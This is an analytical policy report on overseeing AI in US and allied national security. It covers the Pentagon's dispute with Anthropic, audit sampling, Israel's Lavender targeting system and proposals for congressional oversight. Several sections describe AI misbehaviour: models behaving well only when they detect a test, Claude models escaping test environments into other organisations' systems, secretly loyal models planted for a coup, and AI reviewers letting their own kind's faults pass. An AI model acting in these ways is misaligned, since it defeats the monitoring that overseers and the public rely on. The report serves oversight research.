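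In June 2026, Memorandum 11 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. An article in Just Security accepts that the directive's definitions of autonomy need updating but argues against replacing them. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have appeared by early December.

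Meanwhile, the department is organising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn and that an internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it.

### Why AI systems also need field tests

GAO's audit of responsible AI mainly examined posts, plans and procedures. Auditors can check these with fairly little effort and publish the results without revealing secrets, and an empty post is hard to excuse. But a fully staffed office could still approve a system that fails in combat.

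Suppose target-recognition software detects 95% of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a test range with 20 of each, almost every alert would be correct. In a region with 20 enemy vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, the software would produce about 19 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so more than four in five alerts would be wrong even though its error rates had not changed. To find this out, testers would have to test the software in realistic traffic and record how often operators rejected false alerts. A survey about whether a component has identified risks cannot reveal this problem.

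AI agents are harder to test because their errors can build up over many steps. The department's Agent Network project aims to put agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In Hegseth's strategy, the project extends "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

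A useful test would put an agent in a simulated campaign where the quickest way to complete its task was to exceed its authority, for example by ordering surveillance that a commander had not approved. Testers would check the logs to see what the agent did and whether the operators noticed. The department is already building faster AI simulations under the strategy, so it may soon have a suitable place to run such a test. GAO's auditors have the clearance to read the results and could ask for them without running the software themselves.

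## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon's own testers and AI policy staff are overstretched, but the companies that build its AI models know the models well and can refuse to sell them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to use that position to get assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. The department responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. One federal court has ruled against the government and another in its favour.

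### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

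That autumn, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, a gap similar to one in British surveillance law.

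Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required such wording in the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

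### The designation

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees CDAO and had negotiated with Amodei. Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's hostility in the press and its supposed ability to disable Claude during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás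 Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a military has good reason to look for another supplier, because an operation may not be able to wait for an answer.

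### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

One of the laws, section 3252 of the military code, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models, and it argued instead that it had lost trust in the company.

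Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The department's procedure was also faulty, because it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand and never explained why milder measures would not work. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was still negotiating the contract.

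The government's lawyers admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. The federal court for the Northern District of California also left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one.

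The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant.

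Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch off a model already in use. The majority answered that each new version could bring new restrictions, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation.

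Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate", which the law lists alongside words such as "sabotage", covers only deceptive, deliberately subversive acts, and not the honest enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

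Under the majority's reading, nearly every supplier might meet the definition, because developers train nearly all commercial models to refuse some requests. Most of the limits on exclusion would then have to come from the law's other conditions, which require that an exclusion be necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available. But the majority did not require the department to examine each possible use of Claude before excluding it entirely.

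### Why the two courts disagreed

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
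| Notice | Needed beforehand, since nothing was urgent | Could come afterwards, since the department had to move quickly |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Because the definitions differ, one designation could fall while the other remained in effect. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny.

The statutes do not explain the disagreement about motive. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, which publicly attacked the company's politics, so the measures before her contained more evidence of retaliation. Michael's memo supports both accounts, because he wrote that the company's refusal raised the risk and that its behaviour in the press raised it further.

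On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

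### What a supplier can control on a classified network

A supplier has three ways to limit how customers use its model: the contract, the refusals it trains into the model, and monitoring. All three get weaker when the model runs on the government's own classified systems.

Contract terms still apply there, but Anthropic cannot see whether the department obeys them because it cannot read the department's prompts to Claude. If analysts used the model to profile thousands of Americans, the company would probably find out only from a leak or a contractor who disclosed it. It could then complain, sue or decline to renew, but it could not stop the work. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. Memorandum 11's terms now bar any supplier from interfering without approval.

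Trained refusals still apply on a classified network because they are part of the model, but they can depend only on the information the model is given. A request to summarise a thousand phone records may look the same whether the callers are foreign soldiers or American protesters, and an analyst could split a prohibited task into steps that each look harmless. The department also tests every new version before using it, so it can find many refusals and reject the model.

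Refusals can block legitimate work too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar mistake in combat could get people killed. This risk is the best part of the majority's reasoning, although it applies to any model with trained refusals, not just Anthropic's. The California court found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

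Monitoring differs the most between Anthropic's commercial service and Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. On the commercial service, software can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. An inspector general or a cleared reviewer could still examine the prompts with the highest scores without giving the company any view of military operations.

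A supplier therefore has most of its influence before it signs a contract or delivers a new version. It has the technical skill that many overseers lack, but almost no access to the system once it is in use. The dispute also produced publicity, which is another part of oversight. Because Anthropic sued, the government had to justify its decision in court, and it filed its internal record on the public docket. Few people outside the department would otherwise have read Michael's memo.

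### Other suppliers

One company's limits also have little effect if a competitor will sell without them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic.

That deal reportedly had safeguards of its own. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on. Amodei runs a competing company that had just lost the business, so the memo is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, which suggests that the concern extended beyond Anthropic.

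The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for other suppliers to ask for limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the petition as a warning that US companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor became part of the case against the company, so a cautious supplier would conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses its model.

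### Who should set the limits?

Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the military. Elected legislators decide what is lawful, and commanders answer for obeying the law. If every supplier added its own rules, an officer planning an operation might have to check several companies' terms, which could change for commercial or political reasons. The majority made a similar point, saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

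On the other side, in secret work "lawful" can mean little more than what the government's own lawyers have approved, as it did with the NSA's phone records programme. The specific bans of 2024 are gone, and the weapons testing office has shrunk. If a government has no outside regulator and accepts no limits from suppliers, people have to trust it to check itself.

The department is right that a company should not make the final decisions about military operations. But Anthropic's terms restricted only its own product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. That is much less than a veto, unless every capable supplier insists on the same limits. The department replied that even if it didn't buy Claude, subcontractors could still use it in their work. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

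A weakness in the argument for supplier limits is that the company that sets them can also drop them. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Someone worried about surveillance would be relying on a business that wants government contracts to keep its limits.

Congress could settle the dispute with more authority than either side. A statute would apply to every supplier's model and any the department builds itself, and would remain in force after a contract ends. Nguyen's proposal to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law would not address Amodei's concern about surveillance that is still legal. A stronger clause would limit the use of AI to build profiles of Americans from data that agencies already hold or can buy.

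Limits on autonomous weapons need similar care. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons is department policy, which the secretary can rewrite. A law could require a person to approve each attack on people, but it would need an exception for defences that shoot down incoming missiles, because a missile could hit before anyone gave approval.

Congress could also amend the 2018 law so that limits that a supplier states openly in a contract do not count as manipulation. The department could still refuse to buy on those terms, but a company would no longer risk a national security label for proposing them.

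## Where misuse or misalignment could go unseen

A legal limit on what AI may do works only if someone notices when a system or its users break it. That might be the person affected, an opponent in a court case or an election, an auditor, the company that supplied the model, or an insider. Which of them can notice depends on what has gone wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

A staff member may misuse a system for personal reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Grassley about 12 cases in the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems, in some cases to spy on their partners. An AI assistant would make such misuse quicker, since one question can replace many searches. Auditors have a good chance of catching it if the system logs every prompt, and the institution's leaders usually want it caught. The person affected rarely finds out, and a supplier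 that sees the prompt can hardly tell whether a question about a named person is proper.

Misuse ordered from the top is much harder to detect, because the people who ordered it also control the logs and the internal auditors. Some leaders, such as the CIA director and the Secretary of Defense, can also block certain investigations by their inspectors general. The best remaining chance of detection is an overseer who answers to someone else, or an insider willing to risk reporting it.

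When a model makes an unintended error, at first nobody has a reason to hide it, but it goes unseen if the output looks normal. The losing lawyers caught the invented quotations in two American judges' orders, but they would probably have missed an omission. An auditor can find omissions by redoing a sample of the work by hand.

A misaligned model pursues aims or follows patterns of behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. One bad output from such a model can look exactly like an ordinary error. To tell the two apart, overseers need to see a pattern, such as errors that mostly favour one side or that become rarer when the model is being tested.

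Even developers find it hard to tell misalignment from error. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The company told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. An intelligence agency that buys a model has the logs and a copy of the model, as Anthropic did, but not the people who trained it.

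### Which routes are closed in each institution

| Institution | Person affected | Opponent | Auditor | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Partly open: sees the ruling, not how staff prepared it | Open for what the ruling contains | Mostly closed, except in Brazil | Partly open for commercial tools | Partly open: few people, with a duty of confidentiality |
| Parliaments | Mostly closed | Open for published work | US: closed. EU: open for personal data | Partly open for commercial tools | Partly open: aides depend on the member |
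| Central banks | Closed for rate decisions | Closed: nobody argues the other side | Closed for rate decisions, open for much other work | Closed for models the bank builds itself | Partly open: validators work for the bank |
| Intelligence agencies | Closed: rarely knows | Mostly closed: hearings are usually one-sided | UK and Canada: open to cleared reviewers. US: mainly inspectors general | Closed on classified networks | Partly open: internal channels |
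| Armed forces | Closed in most operations | Closed | Partly open: GAO and the inspector general | Closed on classified networks | Partly open: internal channels |

Courts and parliaments still have opponents who read what they publish, so misuse or misalignment is hardest to detect there in work that leaves no trace in a published text. Intelligence agencies and armed forces depend almost entirely on auditors and insiders to detect it. That may be enough to catch a dishonest analyst, but it is much less reliable against a dishonest director, who can restrict what auditors see and punish insiders.

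The law protects some insiders better than others. The main US statute on federal whistleblowers does not cover law clerks, congressional aides or staff at the intelligence agencies. Intelligence staff have a separate, weaker system that directs them to inspectors general and the intelligence committees. An employee who instead gives classified material to a journalist may go to prison.

### What a sample of outputs can reveal

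The numbers in this example are an illustration. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise intercepted messages, and in 1 of every 1,000 summaries the model leaves out something important that it should have included. An outside reviewer picks summaries at random and compares them with the originals. The chance of catching at least one bad summary is

P = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

where p is the share of bad outputs, r is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer recognises on seeing them, and n is the number checked. The part in brackets is the chance that one check finds nothing. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all the checks find nothing.

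| Summaries checked | Share of bad cases recognised | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | All | About 18% |
| 3,000 | All | About 95% |
| 3,000 | Half | About 78% |

A model that writes a million summaries a year produces about 1,000 bad ones. A reviewer who recognises only half of the bad summaries needs to check almost 6,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,000 hours for one system.

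The formula assumes that the reviewer samples at random from all outputs, that each output is equally likely to be bad regardless of the others, and that the reviewer is equally likely to recognise any bad case. Most importantly, it assumes that nobody, including the model, hides failures from the reviewer.

That last assumption is reasonable for honest errors but can fail in the other cases. Suppose the agency's leaders withhold a few sensitive files that contain four fifths of the bad summaries. The chance of finding at least one bad summary in a sample of 3,000 then falls from 95% to about 45%, even if the reviewer recognises every bad summary in the sample. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and the reviewer sees only test results, the chance is zero for a sample of any size. A reviewer should therefore choose the sample from records of real use, without the agency's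 help.

A reviewer who catches one bad summary does not yet know the cause. To tell whether it came from an error or from misalignment, the reviewer would have to gather many more bad summaries and look at what they have in common.

### How Israel's Lavender system became public

Journalists and insiders revealed the best-known case of an army secretly using AI. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their report, Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Fortune (2024) reported that the magazines also shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian.

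Early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The Conversation reported that another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the people Lavender had marked returned home.

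Abraham's sources said that army staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. If the same error rate applied to 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such link. On this account, the army knew about the errors and accepted them, so better sampling would not have prevented the harm, though someone with the authority to reject a 10% error rate could have.

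The army denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that the system existed and that analysts used it, but disagree about how much the analysts relied on it. Records of how long each approval took and how often officers rejected a name would do much to settle that disagreement.

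In November 2024, a United Nations special committee on Israeli practices raised serious concerns about AI-assisted targeting. Israel does not cooperate with the committee, so the committee could not examine Lavender's records, and its findings do not resolve the dispute between the officers and the army.

The public learned about Lavender from an article published nearly six months after the war began, because at least six people who had worked in Israeli intelligence talked to a journalist. The people on the lists could not have raised the alarm, since they did not know the lists existed. An army whose officers were more loyal or more frightened might have kept the system secret much longer.

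### How far a cooperating developer can rule out misalignment

Misalignment is the failure insiders are least likely to report, because they may not know about it. The best evidence on how well anyone can detect it comes from developers, which have far more access to their models than any customer. In an assessment of its own models published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

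In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It thinks severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It expects misalignment that appears only in certain situations to cause little harm on average, and thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

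METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

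If METR is right, the reassurance will fade as models improve, unless the methods improve at least as fast. A model too limited to hide its behaviour is easy to monitor. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

METR based its review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describes the review as relatively lightweight, so it tests the company's reasoning more than its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

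An evaluator with better access may still be unable to publish its evidence. METR saw far more internal material for a November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers have to take the conclusions partly on trust, as the British public does with those of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

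Even a simple safeguard can fail for a long time. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats. The filters are meant to stop misuse, so the gap isn't evidence about misalignment, but it does show that auditors should check whether a safeguard is running as well as whether it exists.

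A shielded institution that buys a model is less able than Anthropic to make such an assessment because it does not have the people who trained the model.

### The audits that developers promised for the end of 2026

Outside auditors will soon examine the largest American developers, at least in principle. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, each company should monitor its most advanced models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the results.

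The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

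It is unclear whether the audits will cover models that the companies deliver to the government. The word "deployment" is broad enough to include them, but a company can show its auditor only what it can see itself, and it can see almost nothing on a classified network. An auditor could usefully examine Claude Gov before Anthropic delivers it, because any misalignment from training would already be present. To examine the model in use, the auditor would need security clearance and the agency's permission.

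The officials who could give that permission sit on the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair. Between them they coordinate or oversee much of the secret AI use in question, and they have an obvious interest in keeping auditors away from it.

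### AI and the people whose cooperation leaders need

Leaders who plan something unlawful have always needed other people to carry it out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint. Even a dictator, they point out, relies on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell others what is happening. If AI systems could do their work, a few people, or even one, could seize power without their cooperation. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the argument in an interview by Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

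The paper is about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack. It identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone who helps to build a model could give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and serve its hidden master when it mattered. If it later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
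- A small group could get exclusive access to the strongest systems, and so be able to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

The authors consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think established democracies are at risk too. In this report's terms, a secret loyalty is misuse by the person who planted it. To everyone else it looks like misalignment, and an auditor would have to find it in the same way they would find misalignment.

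AI could make a coup easier without replacing a whole army. Successful coups have often involved only a small part of the army, while most soldiers stayed in barracks because they thought the plotters had already won. A coup without any human help is unlikely for now, because software cannot occupy a parliament building and armies still need people to drive, refuel and repair their equipment.

Another objection is that everyone else will have AI too, so courts, legislators and rival companies could use it to detect a plot and organise against the plotters. This is persuasive if access stays roughly equal, but it does not look equal in Washington now. The Pentagon is putting AI agents into command systems, while senators' offices have had nothing more advanced than chatbots.

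Models trained to refuse plainly unlawful orders could supply some of the restraint that now comes from soldiers and officials. However, the D.C. Circuit has just accepted trained refusals as part of the case for calling a supplier a security risk, which gives developers a reason to train fewer refusals into their models. Many people would also be uneasy about an army whose weapons decide which orders are lawful.

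The full argument is a forecast about unprecedented events, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. A more modest version is already convincing. When software takes over the work of analysts and clerks, fewer people know what an institution is doing, so fewer can report it. If a handful of officers and an AI agent had been able to run Lavender, Abraham might have had no sources. A leader who replaced analysts and clerks with AI would also lose the staff most likely to notice if the AI began to pursue its own aims.

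### Auditors who use the same models

Overseers, including congressional staff and the Federal Reserve's AI reviewers, are starting to rely on AI, often from the companies whose products they may have to judge. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude was one of the models the company was assessing.

A strong practical reason for this is that a model can read every output, while a human reviewer may manage a few thousand. In the illustration above, an AI reviewer that recognised only 5% of the bad summaries would still have about a 99% chance of flagging at least one of them among the 100,000 summaries. But if it also wrongly flagged 1% of the good summaries, a person would have to find about five real failures among roughly 1,000 false alarms.

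Reviewing more cases can make up for weak recognition, unless recognition is zero. A reviewer built on the model under review is likely to overlook the same things as that model, so it may miss the faults that matter. A misaligned model might also deliberately let its own kind of misbehaviour pass. A model from another supplier is safer, although developers train on much of the same text, so their models probably share some blind spots. An auditor can plant known bad cases in the sample and count how many the AI reviewer catches, but this gives a realistic value of r only for the kinds of fault the auditor has thought of.

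## How the checks compare, and proposals to strengthen them

An overseer who uses AI to check AI still needs access to the institution's records, independence from its leaders and a way to get faults corrected. No overseer in the cases above has all of these.

### Five checks side by side

The table rates five checks, and each rating is a judgement based on one or two of those cases. National auditors are bodies such as GAO that audit the government for the legislature. The table leaves out inspectors general, who are part internal auditor and part outside overseer.

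| Check | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Power to correct | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Strong: a central bank's auditors can read its validation records | Weak: they report to the bank's leadership or board | Medium: the BIS task force expects them to examine AI, but says specialists are hard to recruit | Medium: they can check that someone fixed a model, but cannot overrule the bank's leaders | Weak: the public cannot learn who tested the Fed's recession model |
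| Peer body | Medium: Brazilian courts must log AI use in rulings, but the English panel relies on complaints and breach reports | Medium: the English panel is free of ministers, but its judges assess colleagues | Weak: the English panel is three judges with no stated duty to test software | Medium: Brazil's council can discipline judges, but the English panel cannot | Weak: the English panel's figures omit how many complaints it upheld |
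| Cleared reviewer | Strong: Canada's NSIRA can see everything except Cabinet confidences | Medium: the Home Secretary sets the British commissioner's budget | Medium: Britain's commissioner has six technical advisers, too few to test many models | Medium: British commissioners can refuse warrants, but NSIRA only recommends | Medium: NSIRA published criticism of CSIS, but about three years after the events |
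| National auditor | Medium: GAO saw a classified list of Pentagon AI, but cannot audit monetary policy | Strong: GAO works for Congress, not the Pentagon | Medium: GAO asked about monitoring in ten Pentagon systems, but tested none | Weak: GAO's earlier advice on the Pentagon's AI staffing was still open in May 2026 | Strong: GAO told the public how few people run the Pentagon's responsible AI programme |
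| Duty to publish | Weak: the Fed's inventory lists the recession model, but not its accuracy | Weak: the Fed's Board decides which of its uses are high-impact | Medium: outside economists can check the ECB's forecasts, but not its AI summaries | Weak: known forecast errors helped turn the ECB towards AI, but nobody could order a change | Strong: anyone can read the Fed's inventory |

Some of these checks work well together. A national auditor can use a published inventory to see which systems to ask about, and internal validation records can save a security-cleared reviewer months of work. Adding internal audit to a peer body achieves less, because both rely on people judging their own colleagues.

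None of the checks has strong technical skills or strong powers to correct problems. The binding powers that exist mostly concern permission to use surveillance. In the Netherlands, an independent committee called the TIB reviews ministers' approvals of special intelligence powers, and its decisions are binding. Like the British commissioners, it can stop an operation. But because it rules on requests, it may never hear about a model that analyses data the agency already holds.

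### The double black box

An AI model is a "black box" when even its programmers cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that secrecy makes national security agencies black boxes too, so an agency that uses AI puts one black box inside another. She writes in a Just Security essay, also titled *The Double Black Box*, that outsiders cannot see how the agency reaches its decisions, and the officials who make them cannot fully understand the AI's advice.

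Suppose an agency wrongly reports that a ship is carrying weapons. Without AI, a congressional committee could ask the analyst what caused the mistake. If a model flagged the ship, the analyst may not know the cause, and the committee may never learn that a model was involved.

Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve operations in writing and inform the intelligence committees. If Congress cannot agree on that, she wants it at least to make agencies report how they use AI. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control.

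In her plan, agency lawyers would advise an agency before it adopts a tool. They would consider whether a machine learning model suits the task and which data it should not use. Several agencies would review the riskiest tools together, as they did for targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. In the example of the ship, a lawyer who asked beforehand how an analyst would check an alert might have insisted that the model show its sources.

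Deeks also sees foreign allies as a possible check, because they are likely to know about some American AI tools and the United States needs their cooperation. For example, an ally could share intercepted messages on condition that no model uses them to pick targets. But the ally would need some way to check that the Americans kept the promise, and overseers have little practice at this. The think tank interface surveyed oversight practitioners from eleven democracies. Most could inspect data-sharing with foreign partners, but none reported having audited transfers of data that agencies had bought.

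### Patel's criticism

Faiza Patel co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) accepts Deeks's diagnosis but questions whether the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a single event that a president can approve and report. A model that supports battlefield commanders may run all day and produce thousands of outputs, and Congress would have to decide which ones it wants reported. Patel also asks whether legislators would need inventories, case studies or simulations, and whether they and their staff could evaluate this material.

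Congress could meet part of this criticism by requiring notice of events such as a new kind of use, a failed test or an error that harmed someone. It would still need staff who could tell a serious notice from a routine one, which is a good argument for Deeks's joint committee.

Deeks expects the surveillance court to demand a model's training data and error rates on its own initiative. Patel doubts that it would, so she suggests that Congress require agencies to disclose them. She wants agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices to have minimum staffing and a direct channel to the congressional committees. She also suggested publishing unclassified summaries of the AI inventories that Biden's 2024 rules required agencies to compile. Trump has since revoked those rules, so Congress might first have to restore that requirement.

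Patel was sceptical that technology companies would restrain the agencies. Anthropic tried to a few months later, but the Pentagon found other suppliers and excluded it, so her doubt looks justified so far.

Deeks's and Patel's proposals both depend heavily on Congress. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026) reports that the Republican-run Congress did little to scrutinise the agencies during the first two years of Trump's second term. House Democrats now plan inquiries into firings, low morale and staff cuts. These could reveal whether the agencies lost people who checked AI, but they are not inquiries into the models. A new reporting law would give legislators more information but no reason to use it against a president of their own party.

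### A specialist board for national security AI

Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, had earlier proposed a specialist overseer in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. Just Security published the article soon after OMB's first AI rules left out national security systems in 2024. They modeled the overseer on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and suggested that Congress either expand that board or create a new body.

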